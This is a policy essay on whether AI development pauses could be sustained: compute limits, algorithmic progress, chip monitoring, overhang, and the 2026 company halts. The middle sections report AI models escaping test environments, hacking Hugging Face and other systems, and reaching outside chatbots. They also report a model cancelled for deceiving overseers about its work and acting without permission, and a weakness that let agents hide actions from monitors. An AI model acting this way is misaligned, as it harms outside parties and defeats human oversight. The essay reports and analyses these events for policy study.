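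Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates of this kind and estimates progress of about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50 times. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", but says several different approaches are unlikely to all show rapid progress by coincidence.

The table shows how these rates would affect MIRI's limits if research continued unchecked. The second column compares a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit after five years with the same run today. The third shows how soon a run of 10^22 FLOP could match what 10^24 FLOP achieves today. If the required computation falls by a factor of g each year, this takes ln 100 / ln g years.

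| Algorithmic progress per year | Value of a run at the limit after five years | Time until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 243 times as much | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 100,000 times | 2.0 years |
| 16 times | 1 million times | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 780 million times | 1.1 years |

To hold capability constant, regulators would have to lower the limit every year. If they divided it by 3 each year, it would reach 10^22, the level at which runs need no oversight, in 4.2 years. After that, they would have to supervise runs that 16 chips can finish within a week. The House bill's threshold of 10^25 would have to fall at the same rate, so the bill's provision for yearly adjustment matters more than the initial number.

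The last two rows probably overstate the danger. They show how fast developers reproduce an existing capability, often with the help of data from the earlier model. If governments stopped development before anyone had built a dangerous system, cheaper copies of existing systems would do little harm. The danger would come when a permitted run could produce something better. If the largest models at the start of a halt had used 10^26 FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it would take 4.2 years before a new run of 10^24 FLOP could match them. However, developers could also improve the existing models with smaller amounts of further training, so they might produce a better model sooner.

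Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A similar discovery during a halt could make the limits too loose before anyone noticed, regardless of who had the power to change them. Partly for this reason, inspectors would watch runs between 10^22 and 10^24 to see how much capability a given amount of computation produced.

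The draft's chip limit is measured in computing power, so better chips do not raise it, but they make the permitted amount cheaper. Belrose cited a historical trend of computing power per dollar doubling every 2.5 years. If that continued, the equivalent of 16 H100s would fall from $500,000 to $125,000 after five years and about $31,000 after ten. A limit that now affects companies and universities would then also affect small firms and some private individuals.

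### How far research would have to slow

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the smallest group of chips that inspectors must watch shrinks to a third of its size each year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, so their proposal restricts research as well as chips.

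The restrictions would not have to stop research completely. Suppose the parties could tolerate a hundredfold improvement over the whole halt, or about 6.6 doublings. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that is about 1.6 doublings a year, and if it grows sixfold, about 2.6. The table shows how many of these yearly doublings the restrictions would have to prevent.

| Length of halt | Fastest tolerable progress per year | Cut needed if progress is now 3 times a year | Cut needed if it is now 6 times a year |
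|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 times | 16% | 49% |
| 10 years | 1.6 times | 58% | 74% |
| 20 years | 1.3 times | 79% | 87% |
| 30 years | 1.2 times | 86% | 91% |

A five-year halt could work even if research rules were badly enforced, but a thirty-year halt would need rules that prevented roughly nine tenths of progress, and kept doing so after the original researchers had retired and others had learned the field. The hundredfold allowance is arbitrary, but even with a thousandfold allowance, a thirty-year halt would require a 79 per cent cut from the 3-times rate.

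### Barnett's police state

Barnett claimed that probably only a global police state could sustain a pause for more than a few decades. His argument starts from an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, from which he inferred that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP. He wrote that this much computation cost around $1 million at 2023 prices. It costs less now. By Scher and colleagues' figures, it takes about 280,000 hours on an H100, or $560,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

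Nobody knows how to train human-level AI with 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3 used three times as much without reaching human level. Barnett argues that better algorithms will eventually make it possible, and he points to the brain as proof that human intelligence can run on 12 watts. If he is right, the computation that MIRI's draft permits under supervision will one day be enough to train the kind of system the draft is meant to prevent.

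He also considered an international ban that made computer hardware eleven times as expensive. Computing prices have halved every two to three years since 1945, so at that pace the extra cost would disappear in about seven to ten years if chip research continued during the ban. MIRI's draft forbids that research, but an improvement made in secret would have the same effect.

Barnett thought algorithms would be even harder to control than hardware, because he believed algorithmic progress comes mostly from small-scale experiments and ideas researchers share online. To stop it, governments would have to monitor people worldwide and suppress what we ordinarily consider free speech. He feared the damage would outlast the pause, and compared it to the way decades of communist rule still influence how people vote in the former East Germany. He admitted that his conclusion was uncertain and depended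 on how well humanity can coordinate.

Belrose expected a realistic pause to fail, partly because it would push research into illegal laboratories and countries with looser rules, where developers would take less care. She also opposed a pause that worked, because she thought the powers needed to enforce it worldwide would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse centralised chips and lists of researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, since a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. This argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because someone who thinks it is fifty years away would be accepting intrusive powers now to prevent a concentration of power decades later.

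Heninger's examples of long restraint under ordinary institutions also count against Barnett, but most of them involve large, visible facilities such as nuclear power stations. Barnett's conclusion depends on dangerous AI training becoming small enough to hide, and on research continuing well enough to make that happen.

### Monitoring through the chip supply

MIRI's draft proposes monitoring the companies that make and operate AI chips, not the general public. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three of TSMC's plants can make most current AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory the chips need, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could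 follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site.

This kind of inspection has precedents that don't require the police to watch ordinary citizens. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, and the American nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

Older chips are harder to account for, because many were sold before anyone tracked them. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find, so they expect their limit of 16 to be challenging to enforce. Hidden stocks would shrink over time, because AI chips usually last only a few years and owners could not secretly replace them if new chips were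 tracked.

Better algorithms would make dangerous training runs harder to detect by reducing the number of chips they need. Suppose such a run needs 100,000 H100s today. If algorithms tripled in efficiency each year, the same run would need 10,000 after about two years, 1,000 after four and 100 after six. Detection would therefore go from easy to very difficult within about six years, or four if efficiency grew sixfold each year. If research rules held efficiency gains to a factor of 1.17 a year, each tenfold reduction would take about 15 years. Narrow monitoring of chips is a good answer to Barnett for the first several years of a halt, but whether it remains one depends on the research restrictions.

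Those restrictions require governments to monitor people. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. How intrusive this is would depend on how many people it covers. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions, possibly tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing 5,000 specialists would burden them but would hardly create a police state, whereas monitoring millions of programmers would come much closer to one.

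A ban on publishing would also raise legal problems. Scher and colleagues cite the American rule that some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone writes it down, even in a private company. Courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. Nuclear secrecy also began when governments controlled most of the knowledge, but AI methods are already in textbooks and public code.

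AI systems could become researchers, and the draft lets companies keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence. They added that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if capabilities kept advancing before an agreement took effect. Capabilities have advanced considerably since then. A halt that began now would probably have to control what large models were used for as well as what companies were training, and Scher and colleagues admit that use is much harder to verify than training.

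### Would research slow down without large experiments?

Barnett's argument also assumes that small-scale research can sustain algorithmic progress. If researchers need very large training runs to discover or benefit from better methods, a limit on those runs would slow algorithmic progress too, and governments would not have to monitor as many people.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and compared the computation required. The innovations they tested improved efficiency by a factor of less than 10, and they estimated from other studies that the rest would multiply that gain by less than 10. At small scales, efficiency had therefore improved by a factor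 of less than 100 in 11 years, or at most about 1.5 a year.

Most of the remaining gain seems to appear only in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design. In Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. By extending such trends, Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger runs.

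If this is right, part of measured algorithmic progress comes from companies spending more on computation each year, and a fixed limit on computation would end that part. If algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year, MIRI's limits would take 11 years to erode a hundredfold, so a ten-year halt could stay within that allowance without any restrictions on research. A thirty-year halt would need restrictions that slowed algorithmic progress by about 63 per cent, compared with 86 per cent at the older rate.

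However, the rate of 1.5 is probably too low for runs near MIRI's limits. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated to 10^23, a hundred thousand times as much. They also left out most of the gains from the later stages of training and from better training data. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of recent progress. It also observes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which would be surprising if progress depended mainly on scale.

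Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and some small tests by a team at the University of Chicago. Contrary to Barnett's assumption, the team found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate.

But an amount of computation that was large in the past may be small by the standards of MIRI's draft. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as its predecessor at around 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the amount at which the draft's supervision begins. Researchers could therefore discover something equally important during a halt without exceeding any training limit. They would find it harder to confirm that the method worked in very large models, which would slow them down but probably not stop them. The evidence weakens Barnett's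 case for a halt of about ten years more than for one of several decades.

### The size of the overhang

Improvements in chips and algorithms during a pause make a limit harder to enforce. They also create an overhang, meaning that AI capabilities could jump when the pause ends. Barnett expected that governments would be too afraid of this jump to end a pause. Belrose argued that the jump could be catastrophic, because researchers would have little time to find and correct faults in a much more capable system.

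The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate if we assume that companies return to their old training budgets when the halt ends, that chips have improved at the rate Belrose cites, and that algorithms have improved threefold a year, sixfold a year or not at all. The first figure in each cell is how much more the same money would then achieve, measured in computation. The second converts this into years of normal progress, using k = 0.168 and the recent growth of 0.55 points a year in the best capability scores.

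| Length of halt | Better chips only | Chips, and algorithms at 3 times a year | Chips, and algorithms at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times; 1 month | 4 times; 5 months | 8 times; 8 months |
| 5 years | 4 times; 5 months | 970 times; 2.1 years | 31,000 times; 3.2 years |
| 10 years | 16 times; 10 months | 940,000 times; 4.2 years | 970 million times; 6.3 years |

The jump is smaller than the progress the halt prevented, because without a halt companies would also have increased their spending. But it could arrive within the months needed for one large training run. After a five-year halt with threefold progress each year, the jump would be about 1.16 points on Ho and colleagues' scale, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI released those two models more than two years apart, with several others in between.

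These figures could be very wrong. The value of k varied from 0.12 to 0.20 between the Llama families, and nobody knows whether the formula still holds for a model with a million times the effective computation. A system that could automate AI research might also improve much faster after its release than the trend suggests. When the halt ended, investors might offer more money than before, or less if they feared another halt.

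Better algorithms account for most of the overhang in the table. A halt that stopped only large training runs, as the 2023 open letter proposed, would let algorithms keep improving. If MIRI's research rules worked, a ten-year halt would end with less than a year's worth of sudden progress, and the ban on better chip designs would reduce that further. The draft would also let its executive council cap the yearly production of AI chips, so that companies could replace old chips and expand modestly but not build up a stockpile. Even without a cap, the stockpile would stop growing after five years if chips lasted that long and factories made the same number each year.

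To release the overhang gradually, at the pre-halt rate of 0.55 points a year, regulators would have to account for improvements that continued while they raised the compute threshold. After a five-year halt, the release would take about 3.6 years if algorithms improved threefold a year, and 8.6 years if they improved sixfold. Belrose doubted that governments would manage such a careful schedule and expected a pause to end hastily or haphazardly.

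Officials would also have trouble telling whether progress was going too fast. Ho and colleagues used simulations to test whether their scores could reveal a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. With realistic noise in the data, the method detected the change within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of the simulations in which nothing had changed. A regulator might therefore stop the release needlessly, or wait for better evidence while companies trained another generation of models.

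Pauses on earlier technologies are only a loose guide to the size of the jump. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 ended in a burst of testing. The weapons laboratories had kept working during the halt, much as AI researchers would under a rule that covered only large training runs. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended without a comparable burst, but it was much shorter, and scientists resumed work under containment rules.

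AI progress has already accelerated markedly once, though not after a halt. Ho and colleagues found that the best capability scores rose by about 0.35 points a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. The change came several months before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Ho and colleagues think these models probably explain why progress after September 2024 slightly exceeded the earlier trend. The rate nearly doubled, but capabilities did not jump suddenly. However, companies were adopting new methods as they developed them, whereas after a long halt they would have several years of new methods to apply at once.

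Lifting the limits gradually would reduce that danger, but the remaining limits would have to hold for several more years, when prohibited training would be cheaper than ever and companies would know the halt was ending.

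## The AI slowdowns of 2026 and what followed them

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their training after their models broke into other organisations' computers. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. These halts were pauses rather than moratoria because none of them bound any other developer.

Most of the slowdowns affected reinforcement learning (RL), a late stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. During RL, a model often runs code and uses software tools, so a badly contained model can reach real systems long before anyone decides to release it.

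| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Condition for resuming | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Attack on Hugging Face; signs that the Astra model had dangerous hacking skills | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Safer research systems and wider monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The same | The largest planned RL run | Tested safeguards and more evidence of good behaviour | Restarted on 28 August |
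| Anthropic, summer | Claude models entered real systems during tests | Higher-risk RL environments | New monitoring, and for some environments a manual review | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | Training of the most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | Poor results in tests of honesty and obedience | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The company's own standards | Cancelled; successor released on 17 November |

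### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case what else to resume.

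On 7 August OpenAI gave a second reason for caution, saying that its then-unreleased model Astra might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and voluntarily told the White House about the delay, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

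The public learned of the two-week pause in RL training only after it was over. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed it on 18 August and said the largest planned run was still on hold. The company wanted to confirm first, in smaller runs, that its models behaved well and its safeguards worked. It continued other research and customer products, so the pause did not cut off its income.

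OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once it had put new safety requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI had written the requirements while the run was stopped, and it judged for itself whether it had met them. This made the condition for restarting achievable within weeks, but outsiders could not tell how demanding it was.

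Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Axios noted that nothing guarantees the companies will take enough time, and market pressure may shorten the time they take.

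Some of the new measures outlasted the pause. OpenAI now monitors all RL training that involves tools for models above a certain capability. It estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computation as the activity monitored. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity. A temporary pause can therefore end but leave behind measures that slow development mildly and have no end date.

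### Anthropic's pauses

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company then paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk RL environments. An RL environment is a set of practice tasks with the software a model needs to attempt them and a way to score the results.

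During the pause, Anthropic built an automatic monitor for these environments. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed most RL training, but it kept some environments closed until someone had checked them by hand and others until it had improved the monitor. Lifting the pause in stages resembles Manheim's proposal to relax prohibitions for one type of system at a time, although Anthropic was judging its own work.

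Anthropic had already frozen all changes to its RL environments for about a month in April, because staff were creating them faster than they could check them. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could obtain by cheating, and reinstated each one only after fixing it. Around the same time, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, and most teams had done so by early summer.

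These halts ended on or close to schedule because people knew what they had to fix. An engineer can fix a broken task, and a colleague can confirm the repair. Nobody could similarly confirm that alignment research had advanced far enough to build superintelligence.

*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from September, points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had fully paused. Both had stopped the parts of their work they could not trust, while Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, and OpenAI prepared to release Astra. Anthropic's later postponement of its next model's main training differed in that the company announced a minimum length.

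### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to get onto the internet and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). It expected to need further pauses as AI developed. The newspaper linked the decision to earlier incidents on government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours before announcing the pause. OpenAI later gave the September escape as the reason.

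While training was stopped, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which the company then fixed. It resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not announce it had resumed training until 23 October. For 22 days, twice the length of the pause, other companies had no public confirmation that OpenAI was training again. OpenAI had not promised anyone that it would stay paused, so it broke no agreement. But if the companies had agreed to pause together, each would have needed a much faster way to find out that another had resumed.

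OpenAI ended the pause but still trains its most advanced models without internet access, and intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The rule was still in place on 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described it as the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research. An emergency measure had become an open-ended rule within two months. Of the companies' actions in 2026, this came closest to turning a temporary slowdown into an indefinite moratorium, though the rule limits how OpenAI trains its models and does not stop it from training them.

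OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September was a separate decision. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, tests had shown that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation did not stop development, because OpenAI planned to train the same underlying model further. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

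Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic, which he thought was ahead, respond by releasing no new top model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own or someone else caught up. That pause would have ended on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released at the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its own framework, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

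### How little a few weeks can reveal

None of the five halts in the table became lasting, but five cases are too few to rule out a high rate of such outcomes. If each halt had independently had a 45 per cent chance of becoming lasting, the chance that none would do so was still 0.55⁵, or about 5 per cent. The cases were also not independent, because two companies accounted for all five within a few months, partly in response to the same attack.

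More cases like these would not help much, because the halts ended before any of the pressures described earlier could build up. At the threefold and sixfold yearly rates of algorithmic progress, methods improve by only 3 to 6 per cent in 11 days, so almost no overhang accumulated. The managers who stopped the work were still there to restart it, and nobody had time to form a coalition to keep it stopped. Rivals also had little time to overtake the paused company, which Bostrom expects them to do when a company pauses for longer, ending the pause.

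The events of 2026 are better evidence against a narrower claim, sometimes made by critics, that competition prevents a leading company from stopping at all. OpenAI stopped important training twice in three months, accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and resumed without a rival having forced it to. A leading company can evidently halt for two weeks despite competition. These events don't show whether it could halt for two years, though the companies had already given some indication of their answer.

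### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic once pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without them.

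The old promise had always been weaker than many people thought. Anthropic could revise the policy, and had warned in it that the company might withdraw important commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Nobody outside the company could enforce the policy.

Anthropic's reason is serious, and Manheim raised much the same objection to halts by a single company. But every company can make this argument about its competitors, and if they all accept it, none will stop first.

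The argument also applies more strongly to long pauses than to short ones. Suppose that breaking a public promise would cost a company $2 billion in lost trust, and that each week of a pause costs it $250 million. The company would keep its promise for eight weeks, after which it would do better to break it. These numbers are invented, but the cost of a pause grows every week, while the damage from breaking a promise may not. A company that foresees this has a reason to withdraw the promise early, before a dangerous model makes the withdrawal look like an evasion.

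Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on public scrutiny. Anthropic sets itself safety goals in a public roadmap and promises a risk report every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company describes the goals as "no hard commitments" but says that falling short would reflect poorly on it. Readers of the reports may criticise Anthropic for continuing development, but they cannot make it stop.

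Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments a few months after it dropped the pledge, so it did not need the pledge for a short halt that its managers wanted. The pledge would have mattered if they had stopped wanting a halt, but nothing in 2026 tested that.

OpenAI's framework still contains a rule of this kind. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the framework calls for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical-level model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In a single announcement on 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at that level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It began releasing the model within days. On 27 October, OpenAI released a second Critical-level model, GPT-6.1 Terra, at half the price of the model it replaced, and suggested using it to copy invoice details into accounting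 software.

This did not breach the rule, and the safeguards may well be good enough. But the release of an ordinary office product came just eight weeks after the rule was first applied. A written duty to halt gives little protection against resuming too early if the company that wants to resume also decides whether it may.

### New institutions and their powers

Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed in particular decisions, and pacing across the field, which needs governments and companies to coordinate in ways that others can verify. Most of the pacing that resulted from the summer's incidents has been within companies.

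OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. Previously, a run continued unless someone objected, but under this rule it would stop unless its managers could justify it. According to Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the reviewers include the head of safety, the chief scientist and a senior research manager, each of whom can veto a run. Another employee looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report.

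If three reviewers each independently approved 95 per cent of runs, at least one would reject about 14 per cent of runs. In practice the reviewers would discuss the evidence and probably agree more often. They all work for OpenAI, which can change its guidelines or replace its reviewers. Their veto could sustain a halt against an impatient research team, but hardly against a chief executive determined to resume. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board also oversees some decisions, which makes those decisions slightly more independent of the business.

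In September Anthropic and OpenAI said they would let outside evaluators work inside the companies. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this when they published their findings in October. Outside evaluators can give managers, journalists and governments a reason to demand a pause, but they have no authority to impose or prolong one.

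Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to found a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Common standards could at least help the companies agree on when a pause should end. Whether the body could keep a pause going would depend on what happened to a member that ignored it.

The White House accord of 29 September has the same weakness, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls and bring in outside auditors. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate on safety. That could help the two governments understand each other's fears, which matters in a trust dilemma, but neither agreed to stop anything or to let the other inspect its data centres.

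State laws have more force, though they mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state can fine those that do not. It does not let officials stop a training run. A law requiring audits would not let them do so either, unless it also barred a developer from continuing after a failed audit. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules and promised to support state legislation in the meantime.

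In June the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to Muhammad Amir's article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it pointed out that users could reproduce the flaw that worried officials on competing systems. The order applied to the use of finished models and did not stop the company from training new ones. Still, it shows that officials can act within the existing system when they want to. They can also change their minds, so a halt based on such an order would last only as long as the administration wanted it to.

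On 1 December OpenAI went further and proposed common thresholds for the industry. At each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before building anything more capable. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, says OpenAI wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model. It also reports OpenAI's argument that a company which holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, much the same reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its pledge.

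If a government made such thresholds binding, each would be a moratorium that continued by default until a developer passed the check. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or what would count as passing. Barnett's argument about proof would apply to these details. A company could probably meet a requirement to catch a given share of planted violations, but it might never be able to prove that a model was hiding nothing.

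### Halts on data-centre approvals

Local and regional authorities have also stopped parts of the AI industry's expansion, usually over electricity, water or noise rather than what AI might do. Texas paused data-centre approvals in August 2026, and some American counties and towns have adopted moratoria. Older halts give a better idea of how such measures end.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, with no end date, because data centres were using so much of its electricity. It lifted the halt in 2022 but then admitted only a few projects, which had to compete on energy efficiency. Amsterdam and a neighbouring municipality declared a one-year halt in 2019, then let building resume in 2020 in designated areas, with limits on growth. Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin from about 2022 and expected this to last until 2028. In December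 2025 the regulator made new connections possible again for projects that brought their own power generation.

All three halts ended once officials had rules for choosing between projects, as the American pause on gain-of-function research did in 2017. They lasted from one to about four years, much longer than any of the companies' pauses. One reason may be that the authorities lost little by waiting, while a company loses money every week it pauses.

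Extensions are also common when the new rules are not ready. DeKalb County, Georgia, began a moratorium of about three months in the summer of 2025 and by the end of that year had extended it to June 2026. The county still had to write a zoning law, and until then it was easier to extend the moratorium than to make a decision. This is a small example of what Barnett expects from national governments.

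Local halts do little to slow AI, since a company can usually build in the next county or another country. For that reason they are also easier to keep in place: the local authority gives up some tax revenue but, unlike a national government that halts AI training, need not fear that a rival will gain a military advantage.

### Public support for a longer halt

Whether a government extended an AI pause might depend on how many voters wanted it to. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and they say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated this. The second poll is a useful check because the institute published its own in October 2025, the same month it launched its Statement on Superintelligence.

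According to the institute's own summary, the 64 per cent included both people who wanted to wait until experts declared superintelligence safe and people who thought nobody should ever develop it. Both groups would support starting a halt but might disagree about ending it, because the second would want it to continue even after experts declared a system safe. The combined figure does not show how large the second group is, though its members would be the most reliable supporters of an indefinite moratorium.

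Roussel and colleagues report that in 2023 about 60 per cent of Americans supported the institute's proposed six-month pause. The 2025 question described a halt with no time limit and got a similar level of support. The questions differ too much to show a trend. But people may care less about the length of a halt than about whether they trust the companies. If so, a government could extend a pause without losing much of the support for it. Or respondents may never have thought about the length.

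Respondents to these polls were not asked to weigh a halt against new medicines, cheaper services or a Chinese lead. Public support is also a poor guide to what legislatures do, as the lapse of the popular ban on semi-automatic weapons showed. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, but this does not show that any of them would change their vote because of it.

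In 2026, the people with the most power over a halt were less favourable to one than the public was. Shortly after his meeting with Xi, Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", and that others wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading China by a lot. In September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, as the Indian news site ETV Bharat reported.

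Zuckerberg's example fits the year's pattern of companies accepting delays that they controlled. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic went further and called for a slowdown across the industry. But they would need the federal government to bind competitors such as Meta, and in the autumn of 2026 the president opposed it.
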